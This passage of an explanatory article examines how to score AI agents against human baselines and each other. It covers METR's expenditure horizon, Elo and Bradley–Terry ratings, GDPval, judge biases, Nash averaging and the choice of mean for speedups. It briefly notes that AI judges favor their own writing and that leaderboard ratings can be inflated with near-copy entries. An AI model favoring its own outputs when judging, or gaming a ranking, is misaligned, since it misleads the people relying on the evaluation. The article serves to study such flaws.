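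METR draws the human curve as a straight line, so each further 1% improvement costs the same. The cost did stay fairly steady while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, although one would expect it to rise as ideas run out. Before that, when contributors were mostly importing known techniques, a 1% improvement cost only about $200. The steady pattern may not last, and Brunborg's sixfold speedup in October broke sharply from it.

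For the agents' curves, METR used the gains that survived its re-runs. Each run cost up to $10,000, and in most runs 70–90% of that cost came from experiments on graphics processors. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were $0. The other four models' horizons ranged from $600 to $3,300. GPT-5.5's was $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest at $3,300.

Opus 4.8 was better value than a human contributor for budgets below $3,300, which would pay for 22 hours of a contributor's time, and worse value for larger budgets. Achieving its full gain of about 1.5% with human work would have cost about $3,750. Achieving only the part that the speedrun's maintainer would accept, about 0.9%, would have cost $2,250. METR values the human work behind all the records up to April 2026 at roughly $250,000 and concludes that agents working alone had so far had little effect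 on the speedrun's progress.

### How much the horizon depends on the human price

METR recalculated the horizons for two other prices of human work. The gains in the table are each horizon divided by the price of a 1% gain.

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain at the crossing | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain at the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
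| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

Changing the human price tenfold changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. At $2,500 or more, the human line meets the flat part of the agent's curve, where the agent has already made most of its gains, and the horizon grows roughly in line with the price. At $1,000, people make progress so cheaply that they overtake the agent almost immediately. The contributors' six records cost from about $600 to $8,000 per 1%, so neither extreme is implausible.

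The $14,400 figure needs extra care because it is above the $10,000 limit on each run. It is the price of a 1.44% gain, roughly the gain Opus 4.8 had reached when it stopped. If Opus 4.8 would have improved further with a larger budget, its horizon at that price would be longer.

Opus 4.8 leads at the two higher prices and GPT-5.5 leads at $1,000, though METR argues that the order of the models is roughly the same at every price. METR also expects that a less wasteful set-up would make little difference to the horizons. That seems right at $2,500, where Opus 4.8's horizon would rise only from $3,300 to $3,750 even if its whole 1.5% gain had cost nothing. But at $1,000, its horizon could rise from $120 to as much as $1,500.

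Because the price of human labor matters so much, a grader should publish the agent's whole curve along with the horizon. A company can then find the crossing from its own engineers' cost.

The July study also doesn't cover many stronger models, including Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 might do better because it wastes less effort on dead ends and, according to Anthropic, needs 26% fewer compute steps for similar performance. If those steps are the model's own work, which made up only 10–30% of the cost of most runs, the reduction would directly lower the total cost by only about 3–8%. Running fewer useless experiments would save more, and better ideas would increase the maximum gain the agent can achieve. By September, METR (2026) was using a "Budget NanoGPT Speedrun", a constrained version of the contest, in its pre-release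 evaluation of Opus 5.5.

### When agents are ahead at every budget

If an agent beats people at every budget, the two curves never cross and the expenditure horizon is undefined. This may soon be common on optimization tasks, since Kinniment and colleagues already find that public models usually match or beat METR's human participants on them. The horizon also becomes unreliable shortly before agents reach that point, because when the two curves rise at nearly the same rate, a small error in either one can move the crossing a long way.

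A grader can then report what the agent's own spending buys. Suppose two later agents, P and Q, work on the sales program with three different budgets:

| Spending | Agent P (seconds) | Agent Q (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| $200 | 18.0 | 17.5 |
| $400 | 16.2 | 17.0 |

The engineers needed $8,000 to reach 20 seconds, so a comparison with them no longer helps the company choose between P and Q. The company can instead compare the agents' own curves, which show that Q is better with $100 or $200 and P is better with $400. Each doubling of the budget cuts P's running time by 10% and Q's by about 3%. As an elasticity, this means that a 1% increase in spending cuts P's running time by about 0.15% and Q's by about 0.04%. These rates apply only to the budgets the grader tested. If P's running time kept falling at the same rate, it would be below the 10-second bound by a budget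 of $12,800, which is impossible.

Even then, as METR notes in its survey, the ratio of a person's cost to an agent's for the same result remains a useful comparison. P reached 20 seconds for $100 and an engineer needs $8,000, so the ratio is 80. If next year's agent does it for $50, the ratio doubles to 160. But the ratio can be calculated only for results that people have reached, and nobody knows what an engineer would charge to reach 16.2 seconds. It can also rise just because computing gets cheaper, without any agent finding a better program.

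### People with an older model as the reference

Human references are also becoming harder to collect, because fewer people will work without AI. METR found in early 2025 that AI tools made experienced developers about 20% slower, and it started a larger experiment that August to see whether this had changed. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) say they no longer trust the new experiment's results, partly because many developers declined to take part rather than do some of their tasks without AI. If the people who benefit most from AI stay away, the experiment will underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

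METR's pilot fine-tuning study, published on November 30, 2026, didn't need an unaided group because all participants had AI help and were randomly assigned which model they used. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 active hours, compared with eight for the Opus 4.6 group, which METR reports as a speed-up of 1.8 times.

People working with an older model can replace unaided people as the human baseline. People are willing to join such a group, and its progress over time gives the grader a human curve for converting an agent's scores. If the older model's help is useful, this curve is higher than the unaided one. A new agent that beats unaided engineers at every budget may still fall behind engineers who use last year's model, and then its expenditure horizon can be calculated again. METR's early result suggests that AI help doesn't always raise the curve, so the grader has to measure whether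 it does.

The figure of 1.8 comes from a pilot on one task and applies to one level of performance. People with Fable 5 might have a larger or smaller advantage in reaching a result that takes the Opus 4.6 group 40 hours. Ratios between successive generations can be multiplied only if they hold at the same level of performance. If that were true, and people with a later model were 1.5 times as fast as the Fable 5 group, they would be 2.7 times as fast as the Opus 4.6 group.

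Active hours also leave out the cost of the models. At $100 an hour, saving 3.6 hours is worth $360, and the saving disappears if Fable 5 costs $360 more to run than Opus 4.6 over the same job. To compare value for money, a grader has to add each group's AI and computing costs to its wages.

The reference can also be lost if a developer withdraws the older model, because the grader can then no longer add people to the group using it or give that group a new task. Before that happens, the grader can run a second group with a newer model alongside the first, as METR did, and use the second group as the next reference.

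## Ranking agents by pairwise comparison

A grader who has no useful human references left can still compare the agents with one another. The grader only needs to know which of two agents did better, and doesn't have to find the best possible result, prove a bound or put a price on human work.

Pairwise comparison has two uses. If the results are already measured, the grader compares them task by task. Agent Z's 20-second sales program beats Agent Y's 25-second one, and a difference within the timing noise counts as a tie. If the objective leaves out part of what matters, the grader can show a judge two solutions and ask which is better. Z's program is faster, for example, but its code might be so tangled that the company would rather maintain Y's. The ranking is calculated the same way in both cases, but a judged comparison also depends on how good the judge is.

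### From wins to ratings

The usual way to turn wins into numbers is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each agent a strength *π* and assumes that

probability that *i* beats *j* = *π*<sub>i</sub> / (*π*<sub>i</sub> + *π*<sub>j</sub>)

An agent twice as strong as another wins two-thirds of their comparisons. To fit the model, the grader chooses the strengths that make the observed results most probable. At those strengths, each agent's expected number of wins equals its actual number, with a tie counting as half a win.

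*Elo ratings*, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players, put the same strengths on a log scale. With *R* = 400 log<sub>10</sub> *π* plus a constant, the formula becomes

probability that *i* beats *j* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>j</sub> − *R*<sub>i</sub>)/400</sup>)

An agent with a 100-point Elo lead over another is expected to win 64% of their comparisons. A 200-point lead raises this to 76%, and a 400-point lead to 91%. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, because adding the same constant to every rating leaves these percentages unchanged.

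In the AA-3D benchmark, for example, people vote on interactive 3D scenes that models have built. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra in first place with a rating of 1318 and Claude Fable 5.2 in second with 1271. On the usual scale, this modest 47-point lead gives Astra a probability of 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−47/400</sup>), or 57%, of winning a vote between the two.

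Chess federations update a player's rating after each event because players improve and decline. A released model stays the same, so a grader can fit ratings to all the results at once. *MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from Kaggle competitions, rated eight models this way, treating each competition as a match between every pair.

### Three agents with the same rating

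The example agents meet twice each, once per task:

| | Winner on Task A | Winner on Task B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | Y | X | 1–1 |
| X against Z | Z | X | 1–1 |
| Y against Z | Z | Y | 1–1 |

All three get the same rating, although their margins differ widely. Y takes half as long as X on Task A, while Z is only 5 seconds ahead of Y. If Z's program had taken 11 or 24 seconds, the ratings would still be equal.

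Because pairwise comparison ignores how much an agent wins by, the ranking is the same whether the company records seconds or runs per hour, and whether or not the fuel bill includes the warehouse rent. A false speedup of 5,309 times counts as only one win, so it can't dominate an average. But ignoring the size of each win also means the grader needs many more tasks. If one agent beats another on 22 of 40 tasks and loses the other 18, it leads by 35 rating points, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 110 points either way.

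### When agents always beat people

If an agent beats the human expert on all 40 tasks of a benchmark, the best-fitting rating gap under the Bradley–Terry model is infinite. When the expert's strength is 1 and the agent's is *π*, the chance of this result is (*π* / (*π* + 1))<sup>40</sup>. That chance keeps rising as *π* grows, so no finite strength fits best.

Software usually reports a finite rating gap anyway, because it adds a small correction. If the correction is half a win for each side, 40 wins out of 40 produce a gap of 763 points and 400 out of 400 produce 1,161. The second gap is larger because of the extra testing, and the agent may be no stronger. Winning 40 out of 40 does support a minimum lead of about 440 points, because an agent with that record very probably has at least a 93% chance of winning each time.

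Ratings can stay anchored to human performance through intermediate agents that sometimes lose. If an older agent beats people three times in four, and a newer agent beats the older one three times in four, each rating gap is 191 points. The gaps add up to 382 points, so the newer agent should beat people 90% of the time. This estimate doesn't require a direct comparison, but it assumes that both agents won through the same kind of ability, and the errors in each comparison add up.

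When an agent beats every human opponent, games against other agents can still measure its progress. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. A later version, Master, won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals, so those results alone put no upper limit on how much stronger it was. DeepMind then had its programs play one another. AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0 and beat Master by 89 to 11. The published ratings were 3,739 for the Lee version, 4,858 for Master and 5,185 for Zero. The 327-point difference between Master and Zero predicts that Zero would win 87% of their games, close to the 89% it won.

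Magnus Carlsen's record human chess rating is 2882, and the best chess engines have ratings above 3,500 on lists that come almost entirely from games between engines. The lists show which engine is stronger, but the gap to Carlsen shouldn't be taken literally, because engines and humans have played few recent games against each other. Engines also draw most games from the normal starting position, so testers use lopsided openings and have each engine play both sides. Frequent ties can also be a problem in optimization tasks, because two agents that both reach the bound can only tie.

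### Contest places as ratings

ALE-Bench rates agents on a scale already used for human contestants. It runs an agent's program on a contest's private test cases and finds where its total score would have placed on the original leaderboard. The agent then receives the *performance* that AtCoder assigns to that place, a number calculated much like an Elo rating that usually lies between 0 and 3,500. The contestants' average is about 1,260.

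AtCoder also combines each person's performances into an overall rating, but Imajuku and colleagues advise against using it for agents. AtCoder wanted to encourage people to enter contests and take risks, so its formula rewards a few excellent results and gives little weight to poor ones. This raises the ratings of agents, whose results tend to be uneven. In the 2025 tests, OpenAI's o4-mini spent four hours refining each program and earned a rating of 2,104, in the top 11.8% of people, but its simple average performance was 1,520, in the top 22.3%. It reached a performance of 1,600 on 32.5% of the problems, while people with similar ratings did so on 56.2%.

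The strongest system in those tests, ALE-Agent, averaged 1,879 on a ten-problem subset, which placed it in the top 6.8%. It wrote about 1,000 programs per contest, far more than a person could try. Imajuku and colleagues reported that it also finished in the top 2% of a live contest. Agents have ranked higher since then, and the best models in Dong and colleagues' re-scoring beat the median contestant on nearly every problem.

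Performance depends only on place, so an agent that beats the human winner by 1% gets the same performance as one that wins by 50%. Once agents reach first place, Imajuku and colleagues suggest ranking them against each other using their points on each problem.

MLE-Dojo's *HumanRank* score is simpler and has the same ceiling. If an agent would have finished in place *p* among *N* submissions, its score is

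HumanRank = 1 − *p*/*N*

Finishing 50th of 1,000 gives a HumanRank score of 0.95. Kaggle keeps a public leaderboard during a competition and a private one for the final result, and the benchmark averages the scores from both. Unlike medals, HumanRank rises with every team passed, but how much it rises for a given improvement depends on how tightly the teams cluster. A small gain might move a model past 300 teams in the middle of the table but only three near the top. In one competition, the eight models' average score was already 1.000, so HumanRank could no longer separate them.

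One model can have a higher HumanRank than another but a lower Elo rating. On MLE-Dojo's ten computer vision competitions, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average HumanRank of 42.8% and o3-mini had 35.0%, but o3-mini had the higher Elo rating, 1207 to 1177. Elo depends on which model won each competition, not on how many people finished between them. Ten competitions are also too few to make a 30-point lead convincing. Qiang and colleagues acknowledge that Elo doesn't show the size of a gap, and they publish both scores along with performance profiles, which do take it into account.

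### Judging work that has no objective

Much professional work has no numerical measure to maximize or minimize. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,320 such tasks from 44 occupations. People with an average of 14 years' experience based them on their own work. One task asks for a one-page plan showing where a touring band's microphones and loudspeakers should go.

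For each of the 220 public tasks, another professional in the same occupation saw the request and ranked unlabeled pieces of work, one of them by a person. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work judged as good as or better than the professional's. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

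These percentages count ties as successes, so a model that is exactly as good as the professionals can score above 50%. For example, a model that wins 40% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 40% scores 60%. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard gives wins alone as well as wins plus ties, and a reader needs both figures.

The human baseline also becomes less useful as the percentages rise. Ignoring ties, 47.6% corresponds to an Elo rating 17 points below the professionals, and 84.9% to one 300 points above. Going from 98% to 99% would add 122 points, but with 220 tasks, that is a difference of about two. Patwardhan and colleagues planned for this, describing their measure as having no upper limit because stronger and stronger models can replace the professionals as the baseline.

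OpenAI had reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra by late October, according to EconoTimes. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version on the 220 public tasks and compares models with each other. Its second version still used professionals' work to anchor the scale, according to the systems-analysis.ru wiki page *GDPval-AA v2*. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, instead fixes the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600, so the ratings no longer show how models compare with people.

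In late November, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each figure has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of the three is uncertain. On the usual Elo scale, Opus 5.5 would beat the anchor model 82% of the time.

Cost is one reason to use AI judges for pairwise comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues put the average cost of a professional's review at $86. Comparing every pair of 20 agents on 220 tasks would take 41,800 comparisons and cost about $3.6 million at that rate. A grader can skip many of the pairs, because the Bradley–Terry model only needs enough of them to connect all the agents, but the cost would still be high.

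A high win rate on GDPval doesn't prove that a model can do the job. GDPval's prompts spell out what to do and which files to use, and GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their original length. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

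### Can the judges tell?

Judges can often tell which of two solutions is better even when they couldn't produce one as good. Someone who can't improve a delivery route can still measure two routes and see which is shorter. Comparing solutions is harder when their quality is difficult to check, as with a legal argument or a research plan, and harder still when both are better than what the judge could produce.

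GDPval's experts agreed 71% of the time. Suppose there are no ties and each expert independently picks the better work with probability *q*. Two experts then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², so 71% agreement implies that *q* is about 82%. If *q* fell to 60% on work beyond the experts' own level, they would agree only 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Inaccurate judges also reduce the differences between ratings. If one agent's work is always better but judges pick it only 82% of the time, the measured gap is about 270 points. If they pick it 60% of the time, the gap shrinks to 70. So when the top agents on a leaderboard have similar ratings, they may be equally good, or the judges may be unable to tell them apart.

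Agreement among judges doesn't show that they are right, because judges who share a bias also agree. A grader can test the judges directly by taking a good solution, adding a known fault and counting how often they prefer the original. Judges should also do better with more time and the ability to run programs or trace figures to their sources.

When judges can't easily check the substance, presentation may sway them. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work, largely for formatting faults, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Good formatting deserves some credit, since it makes a spreadsheet easier to read. Style can also reveal which model produced the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes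 referred to itself by name.

AI judges have further biases. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only about two-thirds of cases when they swapped the order of two answers, and that judge models could favor longer answers. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models recognize and favor their own writing. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, which implies an accuracy of about 75% under the same assumptions as before.

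*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge GDPval work in pairs and balanced the order within each pair. In a check, this model and two other small ones agreed with each other 72.3% to 77.2% of the time, slightly more than the human experts did. This doesn't mean the models are better judges, since they may make the same mistakes.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes two precautions for another benchmark of office work, AA-Briefcase. Comparisons are shared among Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to reduce favoritism toward any one company's models. Each comparison still goes to a single judge, so the biases partly cancel over many comparisons but remain in each one. The ratings come from a variant of the Bradley–Terry model called Crowd-BT, which allows for unreliable judges. If *p* is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability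 and *η* is the judge's reliability,

probability that the judge prefers *i* = *η* × *p* + (1 − *η*) × (1 − *p*)

This corrects for the squeeze if *η* is well above one half and the grader has estimated it correctly, but it doesn't correct a bias that all the judges share. The judges may also be weaker than the agents they judge. On GDPval-AA, Claude Opus 5 is 136 points behind the leader, so it would lose about 69% of comparisons with the leader.

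### Pools, near-copies and circles

A rating depends on who else is in the pool. Suppose the grader adds the human expert to the example. X and Y each beat the expert on one task and tie on the other, while Z wins one and loses one. Refitting the ratings puts X and Y 136 points above the expert and Z only 91 above, even though all three agents had equal ratings before and none of their results have changed.

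The usual remedy is to keep the pool stable. When Artificial Analysis adds a model, it freezes the AA-Briefcase rating that goes into its overall index. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a gallery of models and their scores, points out that the rating on the benchmark's own page can change afterwards, so the two may disagree. Freezing prevents old scores from moving, but it leaves models with ratings from different pools. A better remedy is to keep a fixed set of old agents' solutions, compare every new agent's solutions with all of them, and publish the result of each comparison so that anyone can refit the ratings.

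Near-copies can distort the ratings even when every comparison is correct. Suppose X's developer enters Agent W, a slightly improved X that takes 49 seconds and scores 1,576 points. In a pool with only Y and Z, W ties with both. If X stays in the pool, W beats X on both tasks, and W's rating rises to 92 points above those of Y and Z. A developer can therefore raise a model's rating by also entering a slightly worse version. This can happen unintentionally because leaderboards often list one model at several settings; four models appear twice among the top 15 on GDPval-AA. The simplest defense is to allow one entry per developer when fitting the ratings and to rate the other versions against that fixed pool.

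Results can also form a cycle, and then no single number per agent can describe them. The program KataGo plays Go far better than any person. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat it in more than 97% of games by luring it into blunders. Human amateurs could easily beat that opponent, but they lose to KataGo, so the three form a cycle.

Suppose a pool of Go players contains ten equally strong versions of KataGo, one trickster and one amateur. The trickster always beats KataGo, KataGo always beats the amateur, and the amateur always beats the trickster. A Bradley–Terry fit puts the trickster 384 Elo points above KataGo and 768 above the amateur. It therefore predicts that the trickster will beat the amateur 99% of the time, although the trickster always loses. A grader can catch this error by comparing the fitted probabilities with the actual results for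 each pair.

### Nash averaging and voting

David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed *Nash averaging* in 2018 to deal with copies and circles. It starts from an imaginary game in which two players each secretly choose an agent, and the player whose agent wins more tasks collects the difference. A careful player chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the opponent no choice that would come out ahead on average. If several such mixtures exist, the method uses the most even one. An agent's rating is its average result against the mixture. (The original version uses the logarithm of the odds of winning, but net wins make the arithmetic easier.)

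With W, X, Y and Z in the pool, a careful player never chooses X, since W would beat it twice. The mixture is one-third each of W, Y and Z. Those three get a rating of 0, and X gets −2/3. Removing X doesn't change the other ratings, so W no longer benefits from having a weaker copy in the pool. Adding the human expert doesn't separate X, Y and Z either.

This stability has a drawback. If a new agent beats X, Y and Z on both tasks, a careful player always chooses it, and the other three all get −2. They would tie even if X had always beaten Y. Nash averaging therefore works best when several agents are competitive at the top, and it can provide little information about the rest once one agent dominates.

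In 2023, Marc Lanctot and colleagues developed another approach, which treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents. The grader can then use election rules designed to handle circles and copies. One of them, *ranked pairs*, accepts pairwise results in order from most to least lopsided, skipping any that would complete a circle.

Suppose three agents attempt 20 tasks. P beats Q by 15 tasks to 5, Q beats R by 13 to 7, and R beats P by 12 to 8. The methods disagree:

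| Method | Ranking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | P, R, Q | P has 23 wins in total, R has 19 and Q has 18 |
| Ranked pairs | P, Q, R | The rule skips R's win over P, the narrowest of the three |
| Nash averaging | All equal | Each agent breaks even against the mixture |

Bradley–Terry ranks R above Q, although Q beat R, because R did better against P than Q did. Ranked pairs keeps Q's win over R but discards R's win over P. Someone who wants one agent for general use might accept either ranking, but someone choosing only between Q and R should look at the 20 tasks on which they were compared and ignore P.

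No voting rule removes every problem of this kind. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more candidates, only a rule that always follows one voter can meet three conditions: it turns every possible set of rankings into an overall ranking, it respects unanimous preferences, and it orders each pair without regard to the other candidates. Arrow's result doesn't apply to a score normalized against a fixed expert, because that score uses margins as well as order, and adding a new agent can't change an old agent's score.

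Voting also leaves the main example unresolved, because the agents rank Z, Y, X on Task A and X, Y, Z on Task B. Counting first places puts Y last, counting last places puts Y first, and both rules leave X and Z tied. To separate X from Z, the grader needs more tasks or has to use the margins again.

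## Combining tasks into one score

Combining margins from different tasks requires deciding how much a gain on one task is worth against a loss on another. Agent Z's sales program is 5 seconds faster than Agent Y's, but its contest entry is 50 points worse. No measurement can show which difference matters more, so the company has to decide. Every averaging formula sets a trade-off between the tasks, including the plain average people use to avoid choosing one.

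### How equal weights become unequal

Most benchmarks average their task scores with equal weights, but a task's influence on the result also depends on its units. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) points out that GLUE, a set of language tests, takes a simple average of accuracies, correlation coefficients and other measures. A gain of 0.05 counts the same on each measure, even though it may be much harder to achieve on some than on others.

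Tasks with more room for improvement also add more to the combined score. In an earlier round of *Accelerate Bench*, two of the 32 tasks (a solver for large systems of equations and a text generator) accounted for 22.1% of the points agents earned for running time saved. When the developers scored the same runs by the logarithm of the speedup, their share rose to 38.4%.

Rescaling every task so that the best result scores 1 removes this imbalance but can magnify noise. On a task based on the climate model ICON, the best agent saved only about 2% of the running time. If that saving scores 1, a 1% timing error changes the score by almost 0.5.

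A combined score also gives more weight to skills that several tasks test. Five of the 47 tasks in *Frontier-Eng* concern inventory planning and only one concerns investment portfolios, so an agent that is good at inventory planning gets credit for it five times. The benchmark therefore also reports results for each of its five engineering categories.

### What each mean assumes

Suppose an agent makes one program ten times as fast and leaves another unchanged. The three usual means of the speedups *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>n</sub> give very different results:

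| Mean | Formula | Result for speedups of 10 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | (*r*<sub>1</sub> + … + *r*<sub>n</sub>) / *n* | 5.5 |
| Geometric | (*r*<sub>1</sub> × … × *r*<sub>n</sub>)<sup>1/*n*</sup> | 3.16 |
| Harmonic | *n* / (1/*r*<sub>1</sub> + … + 1/*r*<sub>n</sub>) | 1.82 |

The right mean depends on what a company wants to measure. Suppose two programs each took 100 seconds, and one now takes 10 seconds while the other is unchanged. If the company runs them one after the other, the total time falls from 200 seconds to 110, which is 1.82 times as fast. This is the harmonic mean of the two speedups. If each program has its own machine and the company counts completed runs per hour, the total rises to 5.5 times what it was, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean suits a company that cares equally about each percentage gain, whichever program it comes from.

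Nematallah (2026) turns this into a procedure in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*. The grader first decides what quantity the user wants to increase or reduce, and whether changes of equal percentage or equal amount should count the same. If equal percentages should count the same, the grader uses the geometric mean. If equal amounts should, the grader uses the arithmetic mean when the measured number is proportional to that quantity, and the harmonic mean when it is inversely proportional. The arithmetic and harmonic means usually need a weight for each task, such as how long each program originally ran.

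The choice of mean can also change whether an agent appears to outperform a human expert. If an agent is twice as fast as the expert on half the tasks and half as fast on the rest, its average speed relative to the expert is 1.25 using the arithmetic mean, 1 using the geometric mean and 0.8 using the harmonic mean.

### How the reference changes the lead

In the running example, Z's program is 2.5 times as fast as the engineer's, and its contest entry has 0.967 times the expert's points. For Y, the ratios are 2 and 1. The grader could instead divide by the best agent result on each task, which is 20 seconds on Task A and 1,575 points on Task B. (Contest points have no true zero, but they will do for the illustration.)

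| Reference | Arithmetic mean, Y and Z | Z's lead | Geometric mean, Y and Z | Z's lead | Harmonic mean, Y and Z | Z's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1.50 and 1.73 | 16% | 1.41 and 1.55 | 10% | 1.33 and 1.39 | 5% |
| Best agent result | 0.876 and 0.960 | 10% | 0.873 and 0.959 | 10% | 0.870 and 0.959 | 10% |

Only the geometric mean gives the same lead both times. If *s*<sub>i</sub> is an agent's speed on task *i* and *u*<sub>i</sub> is the reference's, then

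GM(*s*<sub>i</sub> / *u*<sub>i</sub>) = GM(*s*<sub>i</sub>) / GM(*u*<sub>i</sub>)

In the geometric mean, the divisor is the same for every agent, so it cancels when the grader compares two of them. The arithmetic mean adds the terms *s*<sub>i</sub> / *u*<sub>i</sub>, so it weights each speed by 1/*u*<sub>i</sub>. Changing the reference changes these weights and can change which agent leads. The same can happen with the harmonic mean, which weights each agent's running time by *u*<sub>i</sub>.

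Philip Fleming and John Wallace recommended the geometric mean for normalized benchmark results in their 1986 article "How not to lie with statistics". Their argument applies only to plain ratios, not to the log-ratio score. That score also divides by the logarithm of the expert's speedup, so each task's weight depends on which expert is used.

Changing the reference reversed the order of the top two agents in the earlier round of *Accelerate Bench*. GPT-6 Astra led Tencent's Hy4-Preview 1.675 to 1.574 on the harmonic mean of speedups over the starting programs. When the developers divided each speedup by the best that any agent had reached on that task, Hy4-Preview led 0.806 to 0.790.

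The equation solver alone is enough to explain the reversal. Astra saved about 97% of the running time on that task and Hy4-Preview about 99%. The savings are nearly equal, but Astra's program takes more than one and a half times as long to run. The new reference gives the task a lot of weight because the best speedup on it was 89-fold. Kimi K3, which failed the task, fell from eleventh place to last.

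Computer scientists still disagree about which mean to use. James Smith argued for the harmonic mean of computing rates in 1988, and Lieven Eeckhout did so again in 2024 in "R.I.P. geomean speedup". Nematallah objects that the harmonic mean treats a benchmark's programs as if someone ran them back to back. *Towards a Statistical Methodology to Evaluate Program Speedups and their Optimisation Techniques* (2009) rejects the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means as measures of overall speedup, because the programs are separate and someone has to choose their weights. The point about weights seems right. Changing the reference doesn't change the ranking under the geometric mean, but giving equal credit for equal percentage improvements is still a decision about what matters.

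### Which benchmarks use which

*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) is one of the benchmarks that Chen, Sun and colleagues audited. It divides the agent's speedup on each task by the expert's and takes the harmonic mean of these ratios. It uses this ratio instead of the percentage of tasks solved so that scores can keep rising after agents pass the experts.

The choice of mean works against that aim. Suppose an agent exactly matches the expert on 497 of the 498 tasks. If its program on the last task were infinitely fast, its overall score would rise only from 1 to 1.002. If it failed that task instead, Ma and colleagues would score it as if it had left the program unchanged. Its overall score would then fall to 0.98 if the expert had achieved a tenfold speedup, and to 0.33 if the expert had achieved a thousandfold speedup. The paper sets a floor of 0.001 on each ratio to keep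 one task from lowering the score further. An agent can score far above 1 only by beating the experts on a wide range of tasks.

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) runs several tests within each task and combines the speedups using the harmonic mean, to keep one very large gain from hiding a slowdown. If an agent's program makes one test ten times slower and another 1,000 times faster, the geometric mean is 10 but the harmonic mean is 0.2. *Accelerate Bench* notes that speedups of 0.75 and 1,000 still have a harmonic mean of about 1.5, so a grader who wants no test to get slower needs a separate rule. Across tasks, *GSO* reports the share on which the agent reaches at least 95% of the expert's performance, with no extra credit for exceeding that threshold.

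*AscendGYM* (2026), a benchmark for programs on Huawei's Ascend processors, uses the geometric mean of speedups. A task with no improvement counts as 1, so a failure can't make the mean zero.

*OPT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes the arithmetic mean of a different ratio, a model's result when it can learn from its earlier attempts divided by its result when it can't. It also reports the normalized score against an expert. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Between 10 and 20 steps on the machine learning tasks, o3-mini's normalized score rose from 0.63 to 0.65 while its ratio fell from 1.77 to 1.35, probably because its attempts without feedback had improved as well. Because the ratio compares each model only with itself, it measures how much feedback helps and shouldn't be used to decide which model is best.

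*Accelerate Bench* averages the share of running time saved and lists the geometric mean beside it. In the current results, the two columns have different winners:

| | Average time saved | Geometric mean of speedups | Harmonic mean of speedups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% | 3.83 | 3.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% | 3.94 | 2.46 |

The last column follows from the first, because the harmonic mean of the speedups equals 1 / (1 − average time saved) when failures count as a speedup of 1. Sonnet made every program at least 1.25 times as fast as the starting program. Opus had larger speedups on some tasks, but Anthropic's safety classifiers stopped three of its runs, which count as failures. Its large speedups make up for these failures in the geometric mean but not in the harmonic mean. Sonnet is the better choice for someone who needs every program to get faster.

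### What Atari taught about means and medians

Atari researchers ran into the problem with arithmetic means early, because a strong agent could reach hundreds of times the professional tester's gain on a single game. Suppose an agent reaches 0.8 times the tester's gain on 56 games and 200 times on one. Its mean score is 4.3, which suggests performance far above human level, even though the agent does worse than the tester on all but one game.

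Many researchers switched to the median, the middle score when the games are ranked from worst to best result. An extreme score can't distort it, but most other scores barely affect it either. An agent could score zero on nearly half the games without lowering its median.

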